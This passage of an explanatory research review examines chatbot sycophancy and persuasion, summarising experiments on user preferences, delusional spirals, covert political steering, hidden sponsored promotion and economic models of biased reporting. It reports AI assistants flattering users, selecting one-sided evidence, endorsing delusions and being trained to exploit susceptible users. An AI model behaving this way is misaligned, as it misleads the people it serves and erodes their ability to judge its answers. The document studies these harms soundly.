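| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 | −0.03 (could be chance) |

The ordinary chatbot brought the two sides closer, and each side moved about the same amount. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in many the change was too small to distinguish from chance. There was even weak evidence of a widening gap in only one task, in which participants said how much they would pay for coffee.

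Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make people's choices diverge. Only 10 percent predicted convergence as large as the actual result. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that they had just asked the researchers about sycophancy, which may have encouraged pessimistic answers.

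The most likely explanation is that the chatbot was useful as well as flattering. Nearly four in ten of its arguments went against the user's leaning, and people who talked to it made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. People also converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, which would fit their finding that frequent AI users converged more than infrequent ones.

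Convergence isn't always an improvement, though. On the many tasks with no right answer, the two groups could also have moved closer because the model drew both toward its own preferences.

The more sycophantic chatbot raised an argument 59 percentage points more often if the argument suited the user. This removed almost all of the convergence, leaving the gap nearly as wide as it would have been with no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore affected decisions by cancelling most of the benefit of the advice.

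Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot in a later task, from a base of about 65 percent. These differences are tiny, and the last could plausibly be due to chance, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that users always want more flattery.

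Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that companies are adding flattery anyway. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the enhanced one. They found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

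That comparison is more reassuring about the models than about the finished products, because it covered only the first reply to a stranger, without the stored user profiles that increased agreement in Meta's tests. The trend may be flat because companies have settled on the amount of agreement that users like best, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, or because training against sycophancy, of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI describe, is offsetting commercial pressure towards it.

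### Do the findings conflict?

Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to agree gently and one to agree strongly, and left the fourth to behave as it normally would. They then had 200 Americans discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions.

The accuracy-first version was the least popular. On five-point scales, people rated it 0.78 points less respectful than the ordinary version, 0.64 less satisfying and 0.52 less trustworthy. But neither of the agreeable versions did significantly better than the ordinary one. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to a factual question. The accuracy-first version still gave the right answer at the end 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary version and 8.7 percent for the strongly agreeable one.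 The raters never saw that test, so they weren't knowingly choosing a less accurate assistant.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. The neutral chatbot was probably less agreeable than anything a company sells, because ordinary models already lean toward affirmation and the researchers used a second step to strip out any validating language.

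| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user's actions | Endorses them | More agreeable |
| Rathje and colleagues | Challenges the user's politics | Validates them | More agreeable |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Neutral, or challenging | Affirms the user | More agreeable |
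| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy first | Ordinary | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Agrees gently or strongly | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | Encourages the user's leaning | Less agreeable, by very little |

These results are consistent with people preferring moderate agreement. Suppose Luis's favourite level of agreement is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and he likes an assistant less the further it is from that level. He would choose a flattering assistant at 8 over a disapproving one at 1, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and an ordinary assistant at 5 over the flattering one, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's.

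The peak may be closer to a plateau. Conlon and Schwardmann found only a slight drop beyond the ordinary level. Naveed and Fain found none, but with about 50 people per version, they could have missed a small one. They also can't tell how much of the accuracy-first version's unpopularity came from its tone. Although it had instructions to be respectful, people found it less respectful. If tone was the cause, a company could fix it without changing the substance of the answers.

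On this reading, users limit how sycophantic companies make their assistants, but the limit still leaves the assistants far from impartial. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment favoured the user's side in 62 percent of its arguments. Naveed and Fain's ordinary version matched the user's stated opinion 72 to 80 percent of the time on questions where 50 percent would be neutral. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a version less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so their results don't show what a company would lose by offering one. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that it would lose some goodwill.

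The findings on decisions and attitudes also conflict less than they seem to. Rathje and colleagues found no significant increase in the extremity of people's attitudes after they used an ordinary chatbot, which agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann. Both teams attributed the effect on people's views more to which arguments or facts were selected than to flattery. Their results differ for chatbots told to be agreeable, which made political attitudes slightly more extreme in Rathje and colleagues' study but didn't push choices further apart than no chatbot did in Conlon and Schwardmann's. People may hold political views more firmly than views about savings, and Conlon and Schwardmann warn that their result may not extend to matters of identity.

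The evidence on personal conflicts is the hardest to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI, so the difference they found could come from endorsement making people stubborn, disapproval making them contrite, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an additional experiment that compared the effects of affirming and neutral chatbots on 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the affirming chatbot had not made participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame and willingness to apologise are different outcomes, but the result suggests that disapproval accounts for part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

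There is still reason to expect flattery to do more damage in a quarrel than in a tax calculation. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot had the rules of each task and could point out something the user had missed. If Luis asks about an argument with his business partner, the assistant has only Luis's account, so it has less to offer besides agreement or doubt. Anthropic also found Claude more sycophantic than usual when discussing relationships.

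### Do users notice?

Users who recognise flattery can correct for it or switch to another assistant, and they can recognise it when it is strong. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated chatbots built to be highly sycophantic more than two standard deviations higher on sycophancy than chatbots built to show little of it, a very large difference by the standards of psychology.

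Some users test whether ChatGPT is just agreeing with them. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, covering July to December 2025. Some people put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or checked the answer against a book. Others reworded the question to see whether the answer reversed. One pretended to be somebody else. An entrepreneur gave ChatGPT deliberately bad business ideas and reported that it supported every one.

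Many of these users tried to work around the flattery once they noticed it, for instance by giving the assistant a sterner persona or telling it to be blunt. Noshin and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which some people responded by relying on AI less. It is not known how many people leave altogether, and a ChatGPT forum is a poor place to find those who have quietly done so. The posts also can't be used to estimate how common such vigilance is, because the researchers found them by searching for words related to sycophancy.

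Users aren't always reliable at detecting flattery either. One commenter recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable. If the commenter meant April 2025, that is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account.

People mostly notice gushing praise and obvious reversals. They find it much harder to spot one-sided evidence for something they already believe, as shown by the participants who called validating chatbots unbiased. This selective evidence also seems to be what changes minds. If a company toned down the compliments but kept the selective evidence, it would probably face fewer complaints while its assistant continued to mislead people.

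### The protests over GPT-4o

The best-known case of users defending an agreeable model came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The protests show that some customers cared intensely about a model with a reputation for flattery, and that OpenAI would change course to keep them. They don't establish that people missed the flattery, because GPT-4o was also warm and familiar, and users had built habits and creative projects around it. People also dislike losing any product without much warning, as happened here. The protesters don't represent all users, either. Some Reddit users in the collection by Noshin and colleagues blamed the same model for convincing people that their trivial ideas were groundbreaking.

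Half of the chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2, and participants did not know which they were using. They rated GPT-5.2 as more useful and more enjoyable, and were about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for it again, more than three times the effect of the extra sycophancy. After three minutes with each model on a savings problem, participants did not seem to share the protesters' attachment, which suggests that it came from long use.

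Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) observed such an attachment forming in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a Llama model internally to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. About 2,000 British adults then talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. The experiment varied how warm and friendly the model was, not how much it agreed with people, so it is evidence about sycophancy only by analogy.

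People liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best, and too much relationship-seeking put them off. At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the advantage had fallen to 4. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about conversations ending, and more so with the relationship-seeking versions. This rise came mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. Protests over a discontinued model and continued subscription payments could both reflect that kind of wanting.

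### Would they come back?

Companies care more about whether people are still customers in six months than about how they rate one conversation. Cheng and colleagues measured only intention, by asking participants at the end of a single session how likely they were to return. Conlon and Schwardmann offered a real choice of chatbot, but only for another task in the same hour-long experiment, and they carried out the choice for just 1 percent of participants. No one in either study had to pay for the assistant or found out a month later that its advice had been bad.

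Those omissions could bias the results in either direction. The appeal of flattery might fade, as the appeal of warmth did in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, or users might eventually suffer from bad advice and blame the assistant. But users who enjoy a little flattery every day could form a habit that a single session would not reveal.

The longest experiment on agreement itself lasted three weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 people either had no chatbot or discussed personal problems 12 times with an affirming, neutral or challenging one. People consistently found the affirming chatbot more helpful and understanding, and they felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends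 and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who had the neutral chatbot.

This is some evidence against the hope that users tire of agreement. But the study doesn't measure retention, because the researchers paid participants a bonus for finishing. About 84 percent of participants with a chatbot completed every session, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three versions.

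A proper test would vary only the level of agreement, for months, among ordinary customers who were free to leave. Companies could run one. The closest public evidence comes from OpenAI employees, who told the New York Times that users of HH, the flattering update of April 2025, were more likely to come back each day. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, however, did not want extra flattery. The two findings may be compatible, because HH combined several changes, and people may have come back for the improvements and tolerated the flattery.

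## Can an agreeable assistant change what people believe?

Flattery could change what a company's existing users believe, even if it wins no new customers. Opinion polls could detect an assistant that persuades people to change their views, but they might miss one that confirms what people already think, because if people on opposite sides all grew more certain, the changes would cancel out in the average.

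In experiments, assistants have both changed people's beliefs and reinforced beliefs they already held. In the one long test of covert persuasion in everyday use, the effect was very small. The evidence that reinforcing people's beliefs does serious harm comes mainly from a few extreme cases.

### Choosing examples that fit

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat confirmation as a problem of biased sampling. Suppose Luis is 60 percent confident that minimum-wage increases usually cost many jobs, and his assistant tells him about five cities where jobs disappeared. Suppose also that a city picked at random is twice as likely to look like this if he is right as if he is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then doubles his odds five times:

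(60/40) × 2⁵ = 48, or odds of 48 to 1, which is about 98 percent.

That would be correct if the assistant had picked the cities at random. But if it looked for cities that fit Luis's hunch, it could have found five whether he was right or wrong. In that case the examples are not evidence either way, and he should still be 60 percent confident. Everything the assistant told him may have been true, and his only mistake was to assume the sample was fair.

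An agreeable assistant could make a user nearly certain of either of two opposing hypotheses, depending on which one the user voices. Batista and Griffiths prove that if people voice each hypothesis in proportion to their confidence in it, the average belief across all users doesn't change. Suppose 100 people are each 60 percent confident in one hypothesis and 40 percent confident in its rival. About 60 would voice the first and become nearly certain of it, and about 40 would do the same with the second. If the assistant instead gave them enough fair samples of the evidence, all 100 would settle on the hypothesis that best matches the facts.

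The damage depends on how one-sided the selection is. If three of the five examples supported Luis and two equally strong ones contradicted him, he would reach only 75 percent. Real assistants usually offer some opposing arguments, which may be why Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought opposite-leaning users closer together.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Wason. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed each player the numbers 2-4-6 and asked for the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. Players saw three sequences in total, and after each one they stated their best guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. If a player guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot meant to confirm the guess might show 8-10-12 next, and one meant to challenge it might show 2-8-14.

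| How the chatbot chose the next sequence | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However it normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Players with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm. In a fifth group, the chatbot was instructed to make players feel intelligent and correct, but was not told which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8 percent found the rule, so the extra praise did no visible harm beyond that of the ordinary chatbot. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation mostly made the conversation pleasant.

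The gap between random and ordinary selection is large, but some of the other comparisons are shaky. The difference in discovery between examples that fit the guess and examples that contradicted it could be due to chance. About 16 percent of players in the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, which may distort the first figure in the last column. The game also lasted only five minutes, with nothing at stake, and players couldn't look anything up. The result doesn't show that the ordinary chatbot was trying to please anyone. Batista and Griffiths suggest, among other explanations, that it may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it.

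### Would a perfectly rational user be safe?

In Luis's case the assistant answered one question. In a long conversation, each answer changes what the user says next, and that in turn changes the next answer. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their user starts out undecided about whether, say, vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

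1. The user voices an opinion, choosing it with a probability equal to her current belief.
2. The chatbot looks at two new facts, each of which points toward the truth 60 percent of the time.
3. It gives a reply about one of them. With probability π, it picks whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the reply is an honest random pick.

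The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of π, the rate of sycophantic replies, and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it was significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, it happened half the time, and the user became certain of whichever opinion she happened to voice first.

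Preventing the chatbot from saying anything false made spirals rarer, but they still became more common as π rose. Each fact has a 60 percent chance of supporting the truth, so a randomly chosen one supports the false belief 40 percent of the time. A chatbot choosing between two facts can find at least one that supports the false belief 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). So while the user keeps voicing that belief, a fully sycophantic chatbot will usually give her more true evidence for it than against it.

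Chandra and colleagues also tested a user who had been warned that the chatbot may be sycophantic and who estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies. She spiralled much less often than an unwarned user at every level of sycophancy. When the chatbot flattered her more than about half the time, she tended to notice the flattery and discount what it said. But when it flattered her 10 to 50 percent of the time, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

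Combining the remedies didn't eliminate the problem either. A warned user was worse off with a chatbot that told only selected truths than with one that also made things up. The researchers suspect that selective truths are harder to detect.

We can't tell from the simulation how often this happens to real people. Its user has no source of information besides the chatbot, so she can't ask a doctor or a friend, and the researchers chose plausible settings rather than fitting them to data. But the simulation does show that careful reasoning isn't enough to protect someone who depends on a single source.

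### Spirals in real conversations

Chandra and colleagues describe two men who had long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Both men began to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but kept talking to it. The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 such cases by the time of the paper, and some have led to lawsuits.

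In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much higher this rate is than in long conversations that end well.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 users to test whether these people were already becoming delusional and the chatbot merely echoed them. They tried to predict whether a user's next message would endorse a delusion, and the predictions improved significantly when they took the chatbot's earlier messages into account. Users had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them, but its influence on them lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence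 was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, and once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it.

This is evidence against pure echoing, but it doesn't prove cause, because something else, such as a worsening illness, could drive both sides of the conversation. An experiment would settle the matter, but the researchers point out that it would be unethical. The logs also reflect older models, since ten of the 11 users whose main model was known had mostly used GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that in SpiralBench, a test with simulated users, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic and more willing to push back.

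For most people, repeated agreement seems to do much less. In the three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who discussed personal problems with an affirming chatbot were no more certain of their views, and no less intellectually humble, than people who used a neutral one. Their certainty also didn't grow during the experiment. This counts against the idea that everyone who uses an agreeable assistant is slowly spiralling. However, the chatbot didn't remember earlier conversations, which would interrupt the kind of loop that Chandra and colleagues describe.

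### Steering users toward someone else's view

A developer steers a model when it deliberately shapes the model's answers toward an objective the user did not ask for. Crude steering is easy to spot. People noticed at once in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Subtler steering might go unnoticed, but it might also have very little effect.

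Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most realistic test so far in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so only when the subject came up naturally, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the assistant without that instruction, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

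Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equal to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert argument may have had no effect.

The covert campaign failed partly because basic income hardly ever came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered an argument about it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end 60 percent had encountered one. Even so, the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations.

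The arguments also had little effect when people did receive them. Among people who received at least one because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. In conversations where basic income came up, the covert version devoted a median of 54 words to it, compared with 212 for the open version. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

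People with the covert assistant rated it slightly more biased and more eager to persuade, and said they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This suggests that companies could face a commercial penalty for steering users. The penalty may be mild, though, because these users trusted the assistant as much as the control group did, and their actual use didn't measurably fall during the experiment.

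A smaller experiment on the same platform is more worrying. Before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had instructions either to be balanced or to present social media favourably. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. A company that wants to change minds may therefore do better by slanting its answers when users raise a subject, as Dana and Luis did with the minimum wage, than by working the subject into other conversations.

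### How persuasive is AI when it tries?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy. The models moved people's agreement with a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and spent hours preparing. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

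The models' main advantage was volume, at about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers forced them to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, they made only about 12 and were no more persuasive than the coached humans. Accuracy mattered much less, since inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

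Talking to the models also increased donations. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave Save the Children 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something else. The increase was 6.6 pence for people who talked to professional canvassers. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between changing people's opinions and changing their behaviour. Packing a conversation with information about an issue, one of the best ways to change attitudes, was the worst way to change behaviour.

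Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the shift had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. The contrast between 1 point and 21 is therefore less dramatic than it looks, because Velez and colleagues measured the 21 points immediately after the conversation. If that effect faded at the same rate, only about 3 points would be left. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

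Persuasion is most effective when people come for a recommendation and decide on the spot. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". When an ordinary search page put sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one, compared with 61.2 percent when a chatbot was told to promote them. When the chatbot was also told to hide the promotion, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored title, and few people could identify which books it had promoted. Everyone in the experiment saw the promotion, and few would have had a firm view to overcome, so the results are better evidence of what a paying client could achieve in a shop than of how chatbots affect political beliefs.

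Warnings have worked better in politics than in shopping. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's views by about 48 percent, without significantly reducing their general trust in AI. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue had no measurable additional effect. In the e-book experiment, a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label lowered the share choosing promoted titles only from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation of flattery, warnings also helped but did not solve the problem.

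### When would small effects matter?

A shift of 1 point among 10 million opponents of a policy would convert 100,000 people, which can decide a close election. The experiment by Velez and colleagues pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, but a company with its own view would push everyone the same way, so the effects would add up. But the researchers chose basic income because few people have fixed opinions about it, and they expect a smaller effect on more polarised issues.

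There is little sign yet that covert persuasion builds up with repetition. Velez and colleagues surveyed people weekly and found no clear upward trend in the effect. In an unplanned analysis, the effect was larger among people who had given the assistant a chance to persuade them within a day of the final survey, which would make sense if each nudge soon faded. But a company could keep nudging, and an effect that lasts a few weeks is long enough to matter if it comes just before a vote.

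Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic classifier on 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The classifier flagged 0.076 percent of them as having a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming that the user was the target of a conspiracy. The most common way this happened was sycophantic validation. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 like these. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user, and distortion was more common where users were vulnerable.

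Those figures count conversations that another Claude model judged could mislead someone, not people who were harmed. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to others. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the model learned to exploit susceptible users when it was trained on this kind of feedback.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the effect on people who choose their own assistant and use it for years. Velez and colleagues followed people for twelve weeks on a platform they had been paid to use. Someone who has confided in the same assistant for three years may trust it far more, and may have stopped checking its answers elsewhere. People may also choose an assistant because it already shares their politics, in which case the company's slant and the user's own opinion would reinforce each other. Comparing the long-term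 users of two assistants wouldn't show how much the assistants had changed their beliefs, because any difference in beliefs might be the reason they had picked different assistants.

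## When does a reputation for accuracy pay?

Companies have a reason to make their assistants accurate, because people should eventually abandon one that keeps misleading them. Economists have often expected newspapers to face the same pressure. But a newspaper can profit from bias if its readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, or if they want only the truth but can't easily tell which newspapers are accurate.

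### Readers who enjoy confirmation

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers dislike news that contradicts their beliefs and also dislike heavy slant. Papers slant by leaving out facts, never by inventing them. Let *d* be what the data show, *b* what the reader believes, and *n* what the paper reports. The reader's satisfaction is then

*u* − χ(*n* − *d*)² − φ(*n* − *b*)² − price

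where *u* is the value of having any news at all, χ measures the dislike of slant, and φ measures the taste for confirmation. The report that pleases the reader most is a weighted average of belief and data:

*n* = (φ*b* + χ*d*) / (φ + χ)

Suppose everyone in a town believes, like Luis, that the own-wage elasticity is −0.5, while the data point to −0.13. If they dislike slant as much as they dislike being contradicted, the local paper will give them the impression that the elasticity is about −0.32.

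A rival newspaper would give the same impression, because reporting closer to the data would please readers less. The two newspapers would compete only on price, and adding more newspapers wouldn't change either result. If readers didn't care about having their beliefs confirmed (φ = 0), even a monopoly would report the data accurately.

When readers disagree, competition can make slant worse. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A single paper slants toward the middle, even when readers differ so much that it sets a price some of them won't pay. Two competing papers slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, beyond even their most extreme readers. Similar papers have to undercut each other's prices, so the two move apart until the higher prices they can charge no longer make up for the readers they lose. This pressure should be weaker among assistants with free versions, because those versions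 have no price to protect.

Someone who reads both newspapers gets all the facts when one leaves out those that favour a higher minimum wage and the other leaves out those against it. If both slant the same way, she learns only what the less slanted one contains. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that disagreement among readers improves accuracy more than competition does.

The theory depends on how strongly users want confirmation (φ). The experiments on user demand suggest that people want some confirmation from assistants, but only to a limited extent.

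### Readers who want the truth

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) show in *Media Bias and Reputation* that bias can arise even when readers want only accuracy. Readers can't observe accuracy directly, so they judge a source partly by whether its reports fit what they already think likely. This is reasonable, because a source that reports something improbable is more likely to be mistaken. But it also gives a mediocre source a reason to say what people expect.

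Suppose Luis thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a new city rule exempts cafés as small as his. He thinks it equally likely that his assistant is always right on such questions or right only 90 percent of the time. It is actually right 90 percent of the time, and its evidence indicates that the rule covers him. Combining that evidence with Luis's initial estimate gives a 69 percent chance that he is not exempt, so "not exempt" is still the better answer.

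Over many such questions, a perfect assistant would say "exempt" 80 percent of the time, because that is how often it would be true. An honest assistant with 90 percent accuracy would say it 74 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). By Bayes' rule, Luis's confidence that he has the perfect one becomes

- 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.74) = 52 percent if it says "exempt"
- 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.26) = 43 percent if it says "not exempt"

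So agreeing with Luis improves the assistant's reputation, even though he has no wish to be flattered.

Now suppose he phones the city to check. If the assistant was wrong, he knows it isn't perfect, and his confidence falls to zero. If it was right, his confidence rises to 53 percent. The honest answer has a 69 percent chance of being right and the agreeable one 31 percent, which gives the averages in the last column.

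| The assistant's answer | Luis's confidence if he doesn't check | Average confidence if he checks |
|---|---|---|
| "Exempt" (what he expects) | 52% | 16% |
| "Not exempt" (what its evidence supports) | 43% | 36% |

Agreeing with him gains about 8 points when he doesn't check the answer and loses about 20 when he does, so honesty does better once he checks more than about 30 percent of answers. This depends on how sure he is of his view. If he had thought an exemption was only 60 percent likely, the threshold would have been about 5 percent.

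These figures assume that Luis believes every answer is honest. If he knew that weaker assistants lean toward his view, he would give them less credit for agreeing. If nobody checks the answers, leaning stops benefiting the weaker assistant once it suppresses its evidence for "not exempt" about 23 percent of the time, because it then says "exempt" exactly as often as a perfect assistant. A suspicious user therefore limits the distortion but does not eliminate it.

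Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias where people receive independent evidence about the truth. They also find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias.

### How often do people check?

If 30 percent is near the right threshold, ordinary use may fall short of it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked chatbots' references less than 25 percent of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. People were mostly satisfied with the answers, even on systems whose references were less accurate.

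People report checking much more than that. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, and 51 percent said they do so selectively. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68 percent said they always verify factual content.

Part of the gap may arise because people check in ways other than clicking a reference. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that looking for further information online was among the most common ways to check. But people probably also overstate how often they check, because they think they should. On average, respondents to the same survey neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only when something seems obviously false. A click is also a weaker check than Luis's phone call, since the cited page may not settle the question.

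Which answers people check may matter as much as how often they check. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." Such a person will rarely check an assistant that tells him what he expects.

### When a model falls short of its advertising

Cheng and Reshidi work out what a company would do about users like that. Companies advertise what their models do best, such as answering 96 percent of graduate-level mathematics questions correctly. Someone with a question about tax or her business can't tell whether the model is equally good at that. The company gains nothing directly from agreeing with users. But users leave once they are convinced that the model isn't as good as advertised, so the company wants each answer to look as if it came from one that is.

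The question has a numerical answer, like the wage elasticity. The user and the model start with the same expectation and the same bell-shaped uncertainty around it. The model then sees noisy evidence and moves its estimate a fraction β of the way from that expectation toward the evidence. β is closer to 1 when the evidence is better. A model as good as advertised has β = β_H and reports its estimate honestly. The actual model has a lower value on this topic, β_L.

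Before users ask any questions, the company chooses a rule that turns the actual model's honest estimate, *t*, into a reported answer, *r*(*t*). Both are measured as distances from what the user expects. Cheng and Reshidi argue that this resembles training, since a company can't weigh each question individually but can shape how its model turns information into answers. The user knows the rule but not which of the two models she is using. She checks the answer with probability α, which may depend on how surprising the answer is, and a check reveals the truth.

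The company's loss of reputation, measured by the fall in the logarithm of the user's odds that the model is as good as advertised, averages

D(*Q*‖*P*) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (*r*(*t*) − *t*)²] / 2*v*_H

where E means the average over all the answers the model might give. The loss has three parts:

- **Looking different.** D(*Q*‖*P*) is the relative entropy between the spread of the actual model's answers, *Q*, and the spread of the advertised model's, *P*. It is zero only if the two match. This part applies even if nobody checks, because the user knows which answers each model tends to give.
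- **Being checked at all.** A weaker model's answers land farther from the truth on average, even when it is honest. Each check therefore costs a fixed amount, D₀, which grows as the advertised standard rises.
- **Being caught distorting.** The farther the company moves an answer from the model's honest estimate, the more a check reveals. The cost rises with the square of the distance, and it is higher if the advertised model has little remaining uncertainty, *v*_H.

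### Uniform checking and exaggeration

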